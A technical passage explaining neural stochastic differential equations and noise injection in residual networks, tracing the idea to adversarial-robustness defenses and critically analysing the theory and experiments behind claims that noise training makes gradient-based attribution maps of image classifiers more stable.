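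The continuous version needs a continuous source of randomness, and Brownian motion provides one. It is a random path $B(t)$ whose change over any interval is Gaussian, with mean zero and a variance equal to the length of the interval. Changes over separate intervals are independent. Adding it to the neural ODE gives a neural SDE:

$$dX = G(X, W)\,dt + \sigma(X, t)\,dB$$

The first term is the drift, the direction in which the blocks push the activations. The factor $\sigma$ is the diffusion coefficient, which sets the strength of the noise. Over a step of length $\Delta t$, Brownian motion has variance $\Delta t$ and therefore standard deviation $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. With $Z$ a standard Gaussian draw, one step is

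$$X(t + \Delta t) = X(t) + \Delta t\,G + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,Z$$

The drift scales with the step size, while the noise scales with the square root of the step size because independent draws partly cancel. The sum of $N$ independent draws, each with standard deviation $s$, has standard deviation $s\sqrt{N}$. The table shows the total noise after all blocks for $\sigma = 0.4$, assuming the blocks neither amplify nor remove it.

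| Standard deviation per block | 4 blocks | 100 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 0.8 | 4 | 40 |
| $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $\sigma\,\Delta t$ | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Only the square root gives a limit in which the noise neither explodes nor disappears.

Three steps of the earlier example show the effect of the noise. The drift is again $G(X) = X$, with steps of 1/4 and $\sigma = 0.4$, so the noise per block is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ times the draw. The last column also multiplies the noise by the current activation.

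| Block | Draw $Z$ | No noise | Noise of fixed size | Noise scaled by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

In the second block with fixed-size noise, for instance, 1.35 grows by a quarter to 1.69 and then loses 0.24.

In practice, designers pick the noise level directly for a fixed number of blocks, so they don't have to apply the square root, but it matters when comparing networks of different depth. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and the 101-layer versions have 33. Noise of 0.5 per block corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 2 in ResNet-50 and about 2.9 in the 101-layer versions, so the same setting adds more total noise to the deeper network.

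### Origins in defenses against attacks

Jha and his co-authors took the stochastic network from research on defending against adversarial attacks. Such an attack searches for a tiny change to an image that makes a network misclassify it, usually by following the gradient. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense that adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and in use, and averages the predictions of several noisy passes. On CIFAR-10, a network with this defense kept 86% accuracy under an attack that reduced an undefended network to less than 10%.

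One stated purpose of the noise at test time was "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks." This is a concern for attribution because saliency maps are made from the same kind of gradient, so the perturbation could also make the maps misleading to users.

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, multiplied the noise in each layer by a coefficient learned during training. They combined this with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on images altered to fool it. They argued that the resulting robustness was not an artifact of misleading gradients, because their method passed a standard checklist for detecting them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) later re-examined the method and, as its title indicates, disputed the checklist's reliability.

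Two other groups linked noise injection to differential equations. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, added Gaussian noise after each residual mapping and averaged the predictions of up to five jointly trained noisy networks. Under the Feynman-Kac formula, the average of the final output over all random paths from a given starting point solves a diffusion equation, similar to the one for heat spreading through metal. Diffusion evens out sharp differences, so the averaged prediction should change less abruptly with the input.

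*Neural SDE* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) turned the neural ODE into a neural SDE and showed that several familiar kinds of training noise fit the same equation. It was published in 2020 as *How Does Noise Help Robustness?* None of these four groups set out to improve attribution maps.

### Choosing the layers, the type and the size

Jha and his co-authors put noise in every residual layer. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that a high level of robustness to attacks required noise in all layers, not just the internal ones. Rakin and his co-authors also tried adding noise to the weights instead of the activations.

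**Type.** Additive noise has the same size whatever the activation is. Multiplicative noise is proportional to the activation, so a unit at zero receives none. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is close to a third type. If each unit of the block's output survives with probability $p$, and the survivors are divided by $p$ to preserve the average, then dropout adds a random term with mean zero and standard deviation

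$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;|R|$$

With $p = 0.9$, the noise is a third the size of the block's correction. Dropout noise takes only two values, but the SDE replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

The neural SDE experiments compared all three with a neural ODE, with the strength of each chosen separately. The table gives percent test accuracy on ordinary images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

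| Noise | Random term, before scaling by step size | CIFAR-10, noise off at test | CIFAR-10, noise on | Tiny-ImageNet, noise off | Tiny-ImageNet, noise on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.63 | – | 45.19 | – |
| Additive | $\sigma Z$ | 83.65 | 83.89 | 45.25 | 45.39 |
| Multiplicative | $\sigma X Z$ | 83.26 | 83.76 | 46.94 | 46.65 |
| Dropout-style | $\sigma R Z$ | 83.60 | 84.55 | 47.04 | 47.81 |

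The differences among the types of noise are small on CIFAR-10. Dropout-style noise held up better than multiplicative noise under attack, but *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* found that the type of noise did not affect robustness. The choice matters more for the theory, because Liu et al. derive an explicit noise threshold for stability only for multiplicative noise. Jha's equations allow either kind.

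The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the values it is added to. The random self-ensemble used a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others, for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network can partly offset noise of a fixed size by learning larger activations. Wang, Shi and colleagues prevent this by making the noise proportional to the standard deviation of the block's output. Jha and his co-authors tried magnitudes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and call the noise "normalized," which suggests a similar scaling, but they don't define the term.

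Ordinary training does not find a useful noise level. When Rakin and colleagues let it adjust the coefficient for weight noise, the coefficient fell from 0.25 to less than 0.01 in all 20 layers, which effectively turned the noise off. With adversarial training, the coefficients in the first five layers ended between 0.05 and 0.77. Jha and his co-authors trained with the ordinary classification loss, so they had to set the noise level themselves.

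Too much noise lowers accuracy. Jha and his co-authors report this for their larger magnitudes, and *ExplainIt! A Tool for Computing Robust Attributions of DNNs*, a 2022 online demonstration by Jha, Velasquez and colleagues, warns that neural SDEs may be less accurate than ordinary residual networks. A little noise can raise accuracy, as it did in the Feynman-Kac experiments, where a 20-layer network improved from 92.10% to 92.59% on CIFAR-10.

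### Leaving the noise on or switching it off

Noise has to be present during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 20% even without an adversarial attack. After training, a designer can leave the noise on and average several passes, or switch it off and run the network once.

Earlier defenses in this literature generally leave the noise on after training. Jha and his co-authors trained with noise in every residual layer but switched it off to compute their attributions. The noise term $N(i)$ is then zero, and the network has exactly the form of an ordinary residual network, with weights shaped by training under noise. What they call the attributions of a neural SDE are therefore those of a deterministic network, and any improvement in the maps must come from the weights.

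Switching the noise off after training gives later layers somewhat different inputs from those they trained on. For example, if a unit's sum is zero before the final ReLU, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes it above zero half the time, so the average output after the ReLU is about 0.2. Without noise, the output is exactly zero.

Rakin and his co-authors measured how this switch affects robustness. The table shows the accuracy of 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, all trained adversarially.

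| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No injected noise | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Activation noise, on at test | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Activation noise, off at test | 85.2% | 33.9% |

Switching the noise off made no difference on ordinary images, but under attack it left the network less accurate than one trained without noise. The loss was smaller in larger networks. A 56-layer network with weight noise still scored 41.6% under attack with the noise off, slightly above the 40.1% of its noise-free counterpart. A noisy network's robustness is therefore weak evidence of how robust the same network is with the noise off, which is the version Jha and his co-authors explain.

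### How far the method generalizes SmoothGrad

Jha and his co-authors say their approach can be seen as a generalization of SmoothGrad that adds noise to all the internal representations as well as the input. This fairly describes where the noise goes, but the two methods average different things.

Let $S_c(x; W, N)$ be the class score for image $x$ with weights $W$ and internal noise $N$. A direct extension of SmoothGrad would hold the weights fixed and average the gradients over many draws:

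$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x S_c(x; W, N_k)$$

Jha's method first finds weights $W^*$ that minimize the average training loss under noise. It then computes one gradient with no noise:

$$\nabla_x S_c(x; W^*, 0)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of a fixed network, whereas training with noise averages the loss, and this averaging ends before any map is computed. The second formula does not guarantee that the trained network's gradient equals an average over nearby inputs or activations, so the blur identity behind SmoothGrad does not apply.

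Jha's method extends Smilkov's training on noisy images from the input to the internal layers, so it is closer to that training than to SmoothGrad. Wang, Shi and their co-authors used the direct extension of SmoothGrad as an attack. To test their defense fairly, they averaged the gradient of the loss over five independent noisy passes.

The two approaches also work together. In some experiments, Jha and his co-authors ran Captum's noise tunnel on the noise-trained network.

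### Shaping the noise with attributions

So far, the noise has paid no attention to which parts of the image matter. In *Shaping Noise for Robust Attributions in Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022), Jha, Ewetz and colleagues use the network's own attribution maps to decide where the noise should be strong:

1. Start training with Gaussian noise in each layer, at a base level $\sigma$ of 0.5.
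2. Compute the attribution map $A(x)$ with the current network.
3. Drop the outliers and scale the remaining scores to lie between −1 and 1. Call the result $\hat{A}(x)$.
4. Set the next round's noise level to $\sigma\hat{A}(x)$ and continue training.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the training loss converges.

Suppose a map has the scores 4, −2, 1, 0 and 40, where 40 is an outlier. Dividing the others by 4 gives 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 0. The standard deviations for the next round are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The minus sign has no effect because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so evidence against a class gets as much noise as equally strong evidence for it.

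The aim is to make the network robust in the features it relies on most. Jha et al. contrast the method with "Brownian motion" noise, but their equation still contains Brownian motion, and only the diffusion coefficient changes. They report that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way took 36.1% longer than training with plain Gaussian noise.

The paper does not explain how the map sets the noise level in the inner layers of a ResNet-50, which have far fewer positions than the map has pixels and many channels at each position. It also does not specify how much noise the dropped outliers receive. These omissions make the method harder to reproduce.

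The loop could also reinforce errors in the early maps. If those maps are speckled, the strongest noise goes to the speckle as well as to the object. Because noise makes a feature less reliable, the network may also shift to other features instead of becoming more robust in the ones it already uses.

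## Why would internal noise smooth the gradient with respect to the input?

Jha and colleagues computed their maps with the noise off, so the noise can affect a map only through the weights learned in training. An explanation has to show why training with noise would favor weights that make the input gradient smaller, or make it change less from one image to the next. Researchers have offered three arguments: noise acts as a penalty on the network's derivatives, a diffusion equation bounds the gradient, and a theorem limits how far the attributions can move.

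### Noise as a penalty on derivatives

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, calculated what Gaussian noise in the activations does to the average training loss. Take one layer $k$ with activations $h$, and let $\ell(h)$ be the loss as a function of them. Noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma_k$ changes the loss by approximately

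$$\ell(h+\epsilon) - \ell(h) \approx \nabla \ell(h)\cdot\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top} H\,\epsilon$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the noise removes the first term, because the noise is negative as often as positive. In the second term, products of different noise components average to zero and each square averages to $\sigma_k^2$. What remains is $\sigma_k^2/2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$.

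For the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y-f)^2$, where $f$ is the output and $y$ the target, each diagonal entry has two parts:

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\right)^2 + (f-y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial h_j^2}$$

Camuto and his co-authors keep the first part and move the second, which depends on curvature, into a remainder. Summing over all layers that receive noise gives the penalty

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\|J_k\|_F^2$$

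averaged over the training data. The Jacobian $J_k$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every activation in layer $k$, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of its entries. Layer 0 is the image, so $J_0$ is the input gradient. Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training without noise while also keeping these derivatives small.

Jha's networks are classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss. Ignoring interactions between classes, the penalty then weights the squared derivatives for each class by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the class. The weight is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so the penalty is about 25 times weaker on an image that the network classifies with near certainty.

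Dropping the curvature part is safe only under certain conditions. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds noise to recordings of brain activity, gives two. Either the network is close to linear in the directions of the noise, or the gradient of the loss is close to zero, as it is late in training. With squared error, a loss gradient near zero makes the curvature part small relative to the other part, because $f-y$ shrinks while the weight on the squared derivatives stays at 1. It helps much less with cross-entropy because the two parts shrink together. At $p = 0.99$, the loss gradient is 0.01 and the weight is 0.0099.

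ReLU networks don't automatically meet the first condition, even though, as *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) points out, the second derivatives of a ReLU-based classifier are zero almost everywhere. Noise that pushes units across their kinks makes the expansion inaccurate, because the expansion only uses derivatives from one side of each kink. Those kinks are also a suspected source of the speckle.

Camuto and his co-authors checked the approximation in six-layer networks with 256 units per layer. $R$ was larger than the remainder at initialization, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. They also trained small networks with $R$ in place of the noise, and the test loss curves nearly matched those from training with real noise.

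Noise also has an effect that no penalty captures. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) trained language models with dropout and averaged the loss over several random draws at each step. Averaging doesn't change the expected loss, so it doesn't change the penalty either, but the models did worse on held-out text as the number of draws grew. Adding matching noise to the weight updates restored their performance, so the randomness of the updates itself helped.

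### Why rapid variation costs the most

A wave of height $a$ and frequency $k$ has a slope of up to $ak$, so a penalty on squared derivatives grows with the square of the frequency. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(40x)$ is a line with a faint ripple, and its derivative is $1 + 2\cos(40x)$. The square of this derivative averages 3, of which the line contributes 1 and the ripple 2, so the ripple accounts for two thirds of the penalty although it is only 0.05 high.

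Suppose the training data follow this function exactly and the input receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$. Keeping the ripple adds 0.0025 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only about 0.0006 to the squared error. The sum of the two is smallest when the network keeps a fraction $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$ of the amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$, which is 20% for the ripple and 96% for a wave of frequency 4.

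The second-order approximation is rough at this noise level, but this case has an exact solution. If the inputs are spread evenly over a long stretch of the line, the function with the lowest average loss keeps a fraction $\exp(-\sigma^2k^2/2)$ of each wave's amplitude, the same fraction as SmoothGrad's blur. This leaves about 14% of the ripple. Training with input noise and squared error therefore produces a blurred version of the target, and the network's gradient is smoother without any averaging afterward.

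Camuto and his co-authors use Fourier transforms to prove a general version, in which the density of the training data weights the penalty. They also trained six-layer ReLU networks to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Adding noise of variance 0.1 to every layer except the last during training weakened the high frequencies in the learned functions. The target contained those frequencies, so the noise suppressed real structure as well as any spurious structure.

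The penalty is heaviest on the layers near the output. Write $D_k$ for the derivative of layer $k$ with respect to the layer before it. In a network with three layers, the chain rule gives

$$J_0 = D_3D_2D_1, \qquad J_1 = D_3D_2, \qquad J_2 = D_3$$

The last layer's derivative appears in all three terms, while the first layer's appears in only one. Consistent with this, the size of the active weights in experiments with ReLU networks trained with noise decreased from layer to layer toward the output. There was no such pattern in networks trained without noise.

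Attribution uses the input gradient $J_0$, but this gradient enters the penalty directly only if the image itself receives noise. In Jha's equation for the stochastic residual network, noise enters at the block outputs, so every term concerns a hidden layer. *DREG* (2026) proposes a penalty on each layer's derivatives and treats these as a different target from the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

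### How a network can avoid the penalty

Camuto and his co-authors argue that noise in the hidden layers shrinks the input gradient. This gradient is the product of $J_k$ and the derivative of layer $k$ with respect to the image, so a smaller $J_k$ should make it smaller, unless the other factor grows enough to offset the change.

The simplest example is a network with a single hidden unit $h = w_1x$ and output $f(x) = w_2h = w_2w_1x$, so the input gradient is $w_2w_1$. Additive noise $\epsilon$ on $h$ changes the output by $w_2\epsilon$, so the penalty is exactly $\sigma^2w_2^2/2$, which does not depend on $w_1$. Training can therefore shrink the penalty almost to zero by making $w_1$ larger and $w_2$ smaller by the same factor, which leaves the function and its gradient unchanged. The table uses $\sigma = 0.5$ and an input of 1.

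| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Input gradient | Penalty from additive noise | Penalty from activation-scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.125 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.011 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 6 | 0.0001 | 4.5 |

The example proves that a network with huge weights can escape, but training may not produce one, because gradient descent starts from moderate weights and may stop long before they grow that large. Camuto and his co-authors trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They found that noise in all layers brought the entries of $J_0$ closer to zero than noise on the input alone, so the hidden noise did reduce the input gradient, at least in those small networks.

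Other networks did offset the noise by learning larger weights. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) studied networks for noisy analog hardware by adding noise to one layer at a time. Under additive noise, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 learned average weights 13 to 51 times as large as those of a version whose weights were limited to the range from −1 to 1. This happened only with batch normalization; without it, the ratios were between 0.6 and 1.7. The comparison used extreme noise, close to the level at which the network loses half of its accuracy above chance.

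Batch normalization makes it easy for a network to reduce the effect of the noise. A layer can produce activations so large that the noise hardly matters, and the normalization that follows shrinks both together, so later layers do not have to adjust. When the noise was added after the normalization, robustness leveled off, because the normalization had already fixed the size of the activations. The placement of the noise relative to the normalization therefore matters as much as its strength.

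**Noise that grows with the activation.** If the noise on $h$ is $\sigma h$ times a standard Gaussian draw, the penalty in the small network becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(w_2w_1x)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\big(x\,f'(x)\big)^2$$

This penalty depends only on the product of the weights, so rescaling them without changing their product doesn't reduce it, as the last column of the table shows. The penalty also makes the gradient smaller. If the target at $x = 1$ is 6, the gradient with the lowest total loss is $6/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 4.8 when $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

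The result extends to larger networks. Wei and colleagues derived the penalty for dropout in deep networks and found that it multiplies each squared derivative by the squared activation. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) proves that, for ReLU networks with squared error, scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor leaves the dropout penalty unchanged. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) finds the same invariance in deep linear networks.

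Wang, Shi and colleagues use noise proportional to the typical spread of a layer's activations, which has the same advantage. In the small network, doubling $w_1$ doubles the spread of $h$ and therefore the noise. If $a$ is the ratio of noise to spread and $s$ is the spread of $x$ over the data, the penalty is $a^2s^2f'(x)^2/2$, which limits the input gradient itself.

With these kinds of noise, the network can instead reduce the penalty by spreading its output across many units. If one hidden unit supplies an output of 6, the penalty at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 4.5. If six units supply 1 each, their noise partly cancels and the penalty falls to 0.75, while the function and its gradient stay the same. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) found a related tendency in linear networks with one hidden layer, where dropout evens out the size of the weights across the hidden units. Unlike rescaling,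 spreading the output has a limit, because with $n$ units the penalty in such a network cannot fall below $1/n$ of its value for a single unit.

Borras and colleagues found that under very strong multiplicative noise, the activations in some networks with batch normalization split into two clusters, one near zero, where multiplicative noise has no effect, and one far from it. Some layers then tolerated noise with a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ while accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points. A unit that is nearly always either on or off probably switches over a narrow range of inputs. Its gradient would be steep in that range, so robustness to internal noise would come with a rougher input gradient.

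How well the penalty argument applies to Jha's networks depends largely on what "normalized" noise means. If the noise scales with the spread of the activations, simply rescaling them cannot make it relatively smaller, and the argument holds to some extent. If the noise has a fixed size, the blocks can make it relatively smaller by enlarging their outputs, and batch normalization in later blocks can compensate for the larger scale.

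### Bounds from a diffusion equation

In their 2022 paper on shaped noise, Jha and colleagues base their case on the link between noisy residual networks and diffusion. Let $u(x,t)$ be the average final output of the network when the activations at depth $t$ equal $x$, with depth running from 0 at the image to 1 at the end. Without noise, $u$ stays constant along the path that the activations follow:

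$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + G\cdot\nabla u = 0$$

Here $G$ is the drift. If $G$ is complicated, $u$ can change abruptly between neighboring inputs. Noise of strength $\sigma$ adds a diffusion term:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + G\cdot\nabla u + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta u = 0$$

The operator $\Delta$ sums the second derivatives of $u$ in all directions, and the new term smooths $u$. Wang, Shi and colleagues illustrated this on a square with a random drift, where the solution became visibly smoother as $\sigma$ rose from 0 to 0.1. They warn that a classifier smoothed in this way may be less accurate on clean images.

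Jha and colleagues take two bounds from this literature. For any small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$|u(x+\delta,0) - u(x,0)| \le \alpha\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^{\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ is positive, and $\alpha$ depends on the size of the drift. The other bound limits the gradient. In the more explicit form that Wang, Shi and colleagues give, it is

$$\|\nabla u\|_\infty \le e^{-\sigma^2}\,e^{\gamma}\,\big(\|u_0\|_\infty + \|\nabla u_0\|_\infty\big)$$

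where $u_0$ is the function that turns the last activations into a prediction, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly the blocks can pull neighboring activations apart.

For both bounds, Jha and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1 and that the target classifier is bounded and equals zero outside a finite region. The first bound also requires the drift to be Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change has a limit, and the second requires the drift to have continuous derivatives. Image classifiers don't meet all of these conditions. Their class probabilities sum to 1 everywhere, so they cannot all be zero outside a finite region, and blocks built from ReLU units do not have continuous derivatives.

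Even where the conditions hold, the gradient bound is weak. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the level Jha and colleagues used in training, the factor $e^{-\sigma^2}$ is about 0.78, so the noise lowers the bound by 22%. The proof mistakenly uses a diffusion term twice as large as the one in the equation, and correcting this changes the factor to $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, or about 0.88. The proof also requires $\gamma$ to be at least $\sigma^2$, so the combined factor $e^{\gamma-\sigma^2}$ is never below 1. The bound therefore limits how much the gradient can grow through the network but doesn't guarantee that it shrinks.

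The value of $\sigma$ is uncertain. If 0.5 is the noise per block, $\sigma$ is 2 for a ResNet-50, which is outside the stated range.

A more serious problem is that a network trained with noise and one trained without it have different drifts, each with its own $\gamma$. An increase of 0.25 in $\gamma$ would cancel the benefit of noise at $\sigma = 0.5$. Such an increase is plausible because training under additive noise can favor larger weights.

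Another problem is that the equation's solution is the average output over many noisy passes, while the 2021 maps come from a noise-free pass. The average is smooth for much the same reason as SmoothGrad's blurred score, but the noise-free pass follows the equation with $\sigma = 0$, which has no diffusion term. The bounds therefore matter for these maps only if training under noise also makes the noise-free function smooth, which the penalty argument is meant to show.

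### A theorem about the sum of the attributions

The 2021 theorem is about attributions directly. Let $A_j(x)$ be the attribution of feature $j$ in a neural ODE, and $\tilde{A}_j(x)$ the same in a neural SDE. For the worst-case change from an input $x$ to a nearby input $\hat{x}$, Jha and colleagues state that

$$\Big\|\sum_j \big(A_j(\hat{x}) - A_j(x)\big)\Big\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_j \big(\tilde{A}_j(\hat{x}) - \tilde{A}_j(x)\big)\Big\|$$

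The proof has four steps:

1. In a neural ODE, two nearby inputs can move apart at most exponentially with depth. With $F$ the output, $T$ the total depth and $C$ a constant for the dynamics, $\|F(\hat{x})-F(x)\| \le \|\hat{x}-x\|\,e^{CT}$.
2. By completeness, the change in the sum of the attributions equals the change in the output.
3. Noise is said to loosen the limit for the neural SDE to $\|\hat{x}-x\|\,e^{(C+N)T}$, where $N$ is positive and depends on the noise.
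4. A fair comparison requires two networks with the same accuracy on all the data, including the extreme points where the limits hold with equality. The proof then concludes that the neural SDE changes its output less for a given change in the input.

The last step is surprising, because the neural SDE has the larger limit. The reasoning is probably that equal accuracy requires equal separation of the inputs, so if noise supplies part of the separation, the learned dynamics have to supply less and are gentler once the noise is off. Jha and colleagues say that separating inputs more strongly helps accuracy, but they do not spell out this reasoning in their proof.

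Even on that reading, the argument has a gap, because steps 1 and 3 give only upper limits on the change in the output. With $C = 1$, $T = 1$ and $N = 0.5$, the limits are 2.72 and 4.48 times the change in the input. Two networks within those limits could both have outputs that change by 2 times the change in the input, or either network's output could change more than the other's.

Equal accuracy is not enough to complete the argument, because accuracy depends on which class scores highest, whereas the theorem concerns how much the scores change. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes every change in them ten times as large without changing any prediction. The premise of equal accuracy is also doubtful for strong noise, which reduced accuracy in the experiments.

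The exponent $N$ also needs justification. Liu and colleagues analyze neural SDEs by following two nearby inputs through the same random draws. Additive noise shifts both by the same amount and cancels from their difference, so $N$ would be zero. If the two inputs receive different draws, their outputs differ even when the inputs are identical, so no bound proportional to $\|\hat{x}-x\|$ can hold.

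Multiplicative noise does not cancel. Liu and colleagues proved that it makes the separation shrink to zero over time if $\sigma^2 > 2L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the drift. For $L = 1$, $\sigma$ must exceed 1.41. A positive $N$ can still be correct for the root-mean-square separation, because rare paths move far apart while typical ones converge. The stabilizing effect occurs only while the noise is on, so it cannot explain the 2021 maps.

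A perfect proof would still not say much about maps, because the theorem concerns only the sum of the attributions. Consider the score

$$F(x_1,x_2) = \max(3x_1+x_2,\; x_1+3x_2)$$

with a baseline of zero. At the input (1.001, 1), integrated gradients assigns approximately (3, 1) to the two features. At (1, 1.001) it assigns approximately (1, 3). Both sums are 4.003, so the quantity in the theorem is exactly zero. Yet the map has changed by (−2, 2), whose length is 2.83, while the original map has a length of 3.16. The map has moved by 89% of its own size, and the theorem would count it as perfectly robust.

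### From a smaller gradient to a sharper map

If internal noise makes the input gradient uniformly smaller, the displayed heatmap stays the same, because software rescales it first. Reducing the gradient in the small network from 6 to 4.8 would therefore be invisible. A more stable gradient may not look better either. The alternating map for $x_1+x_3+x_5$ is perfectly stable but consists entirely of speckle. If Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that rapid variation in the function appears as fine grain in the map, removing that variation should reduce the grain, but it does not make the object brighter than its background.

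Noise could have a more specific effect on integrated gradients, shrinking gradients along the saturated stretch of the path but not where the output rises. Maps would then look cleaner, because much of the speckle comes from the saturated stretch. Jha and colleagues report this pattern for a network trained with attribution-shaped noise. In both this network and an ordinary ResNet, the output reached 95% of its final value about a tenth of the way along the path. After that, the ResNet's gradients stayed large and kept pointing in similar directions, while the noise-trained network's gradients fell below 0.1 in magnitude and lost their common direction.

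The penalty might explain this selective effect because it acts at the training images, which lie at the saturated end of such paths, and has less influence on the darkened images near the baseline, where the output rises. The diffusion bound does not explain the effect because it applies equally to the whole path.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation of why the gradients of robust networks often look meaningful to people. Within the space of all possible images, realistic images occupy a small part called the data manifold. If a network is more robust to changes that lead away from the manifold than to changes along it, its gradient lies approximately along the manifold and so resembles image structure. They confirmed this pattern in networks trained with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or adversarial examples,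 and also identified a regime in which networks are excessively robust.

A linear model trained with noise on its input shows how noise could smooth the gradient. Under squared error, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the weight in a direction by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the variance of the training images in that direction. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 4%. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so high-variance directions are mostly smooth patterns, and the noise shrinks the weights on pixel-by-pixel speckle the most.

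This reasoning applies to noise on the image. Noise in a hidden layer suppresses directions where activations vary little, which need not match speckle in the pixels. A gradient that follows image structure could also trace the background as clearly as the object.

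## Were the maps of noise-trained networks more stable?

The theory does not settle whether training with internal noise makes attribution maps more stable, so the question has to be answered by experiment. Jha and colleagues relied mainly on the sensitivity score, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The networks trained with noise did better in all 12 of their 2021 comparisons. Most of the improvements were modest, and it is hard to tell what caused the improvements because the experiments lacked some basic controls.

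### How the sensitivity score works

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed this score in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* and called it max-sensitivity. They scaled every map to length 1 before measuring the largest change, to compare methods whose raw values differ in size. Captum, the library that Jha and his co-authors used, instead divides the change by the length of the original map. Either way, multiplying all of a network's maps by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so a network does not score better just because its gradients are uniformly smaller.

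If a perturbation doesn't change a map's length, a score of 0 means the two maps are identical, a score of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) means they are unrelated, and a score of 2 means every sign has flipped.

No program can try every perturbation, so the software draws some at random and keeps the largest change. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 perturbations per image, changed each pixel value by at most 0.1 (the radius), and averaged the scores of 50 images. Captum currently defaults to 10 draws and a radius of 0.02, while Quantus, another toolkit for evaluating explanations, defaults to 200 draws and a radius of 0.2. More draws and a larger radius both tend to raise the score, so scores from different setups are not comparable, and the 2021 paper does not give its settings.

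Wang and colleagues point out that random draws rarely find the most damaging perturbation for high-dimensional inputs such as ImageNet photographs. For example, a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a map changes abruptly only when the image moves far enough in one direction, and that all the values contribute equally to that direction. An attacker who can change each value by up to $r$ can move the image by $388r$ in that direction. A random draw typically moves it by about $0.6r$, because most of its changes cancel, and the best of ten draws moves it by about $0.9r$. A score based on random draws is therefore a reasonable guide to how a map responds to ordinary disturbances such as camera noise, but not to how well it would withstand an attack.

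Yeh and his co-authors discuss two deeper objections to the sensitivity score. A constant map that ignores the image gets a perfect score of 0. Some sensitivity may also be accurate, because a network's output can itself depend sharply on the input, and a map that didn't show this would be misleading. A low score on its own shows only that a map is stable, so they paired the score with a separate measure of faithfulness.

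### Plain noise on three networks

In 2021, Jha and colleagues compared ordinary and noise-trained versions of three residual networks on ImageNet. They trained the noisy versions for 100 passes through the data, at four noise levels from 0.1 to 0.75. Then they switched the noise off, scored the maps of 100 correctly labeled validation images, and repeated the scoring five times. Each cell in the table gives the average score without noise training, followed by the score with it.

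| Map | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.5952 → 0.5510 | 0.5972 → 0.5480 | 0.6204 → 0.5570 |
| IG | 0.5788 → 0.4498 | 0.5958 → 0.4940 | 0.6068 → 0.4976 |
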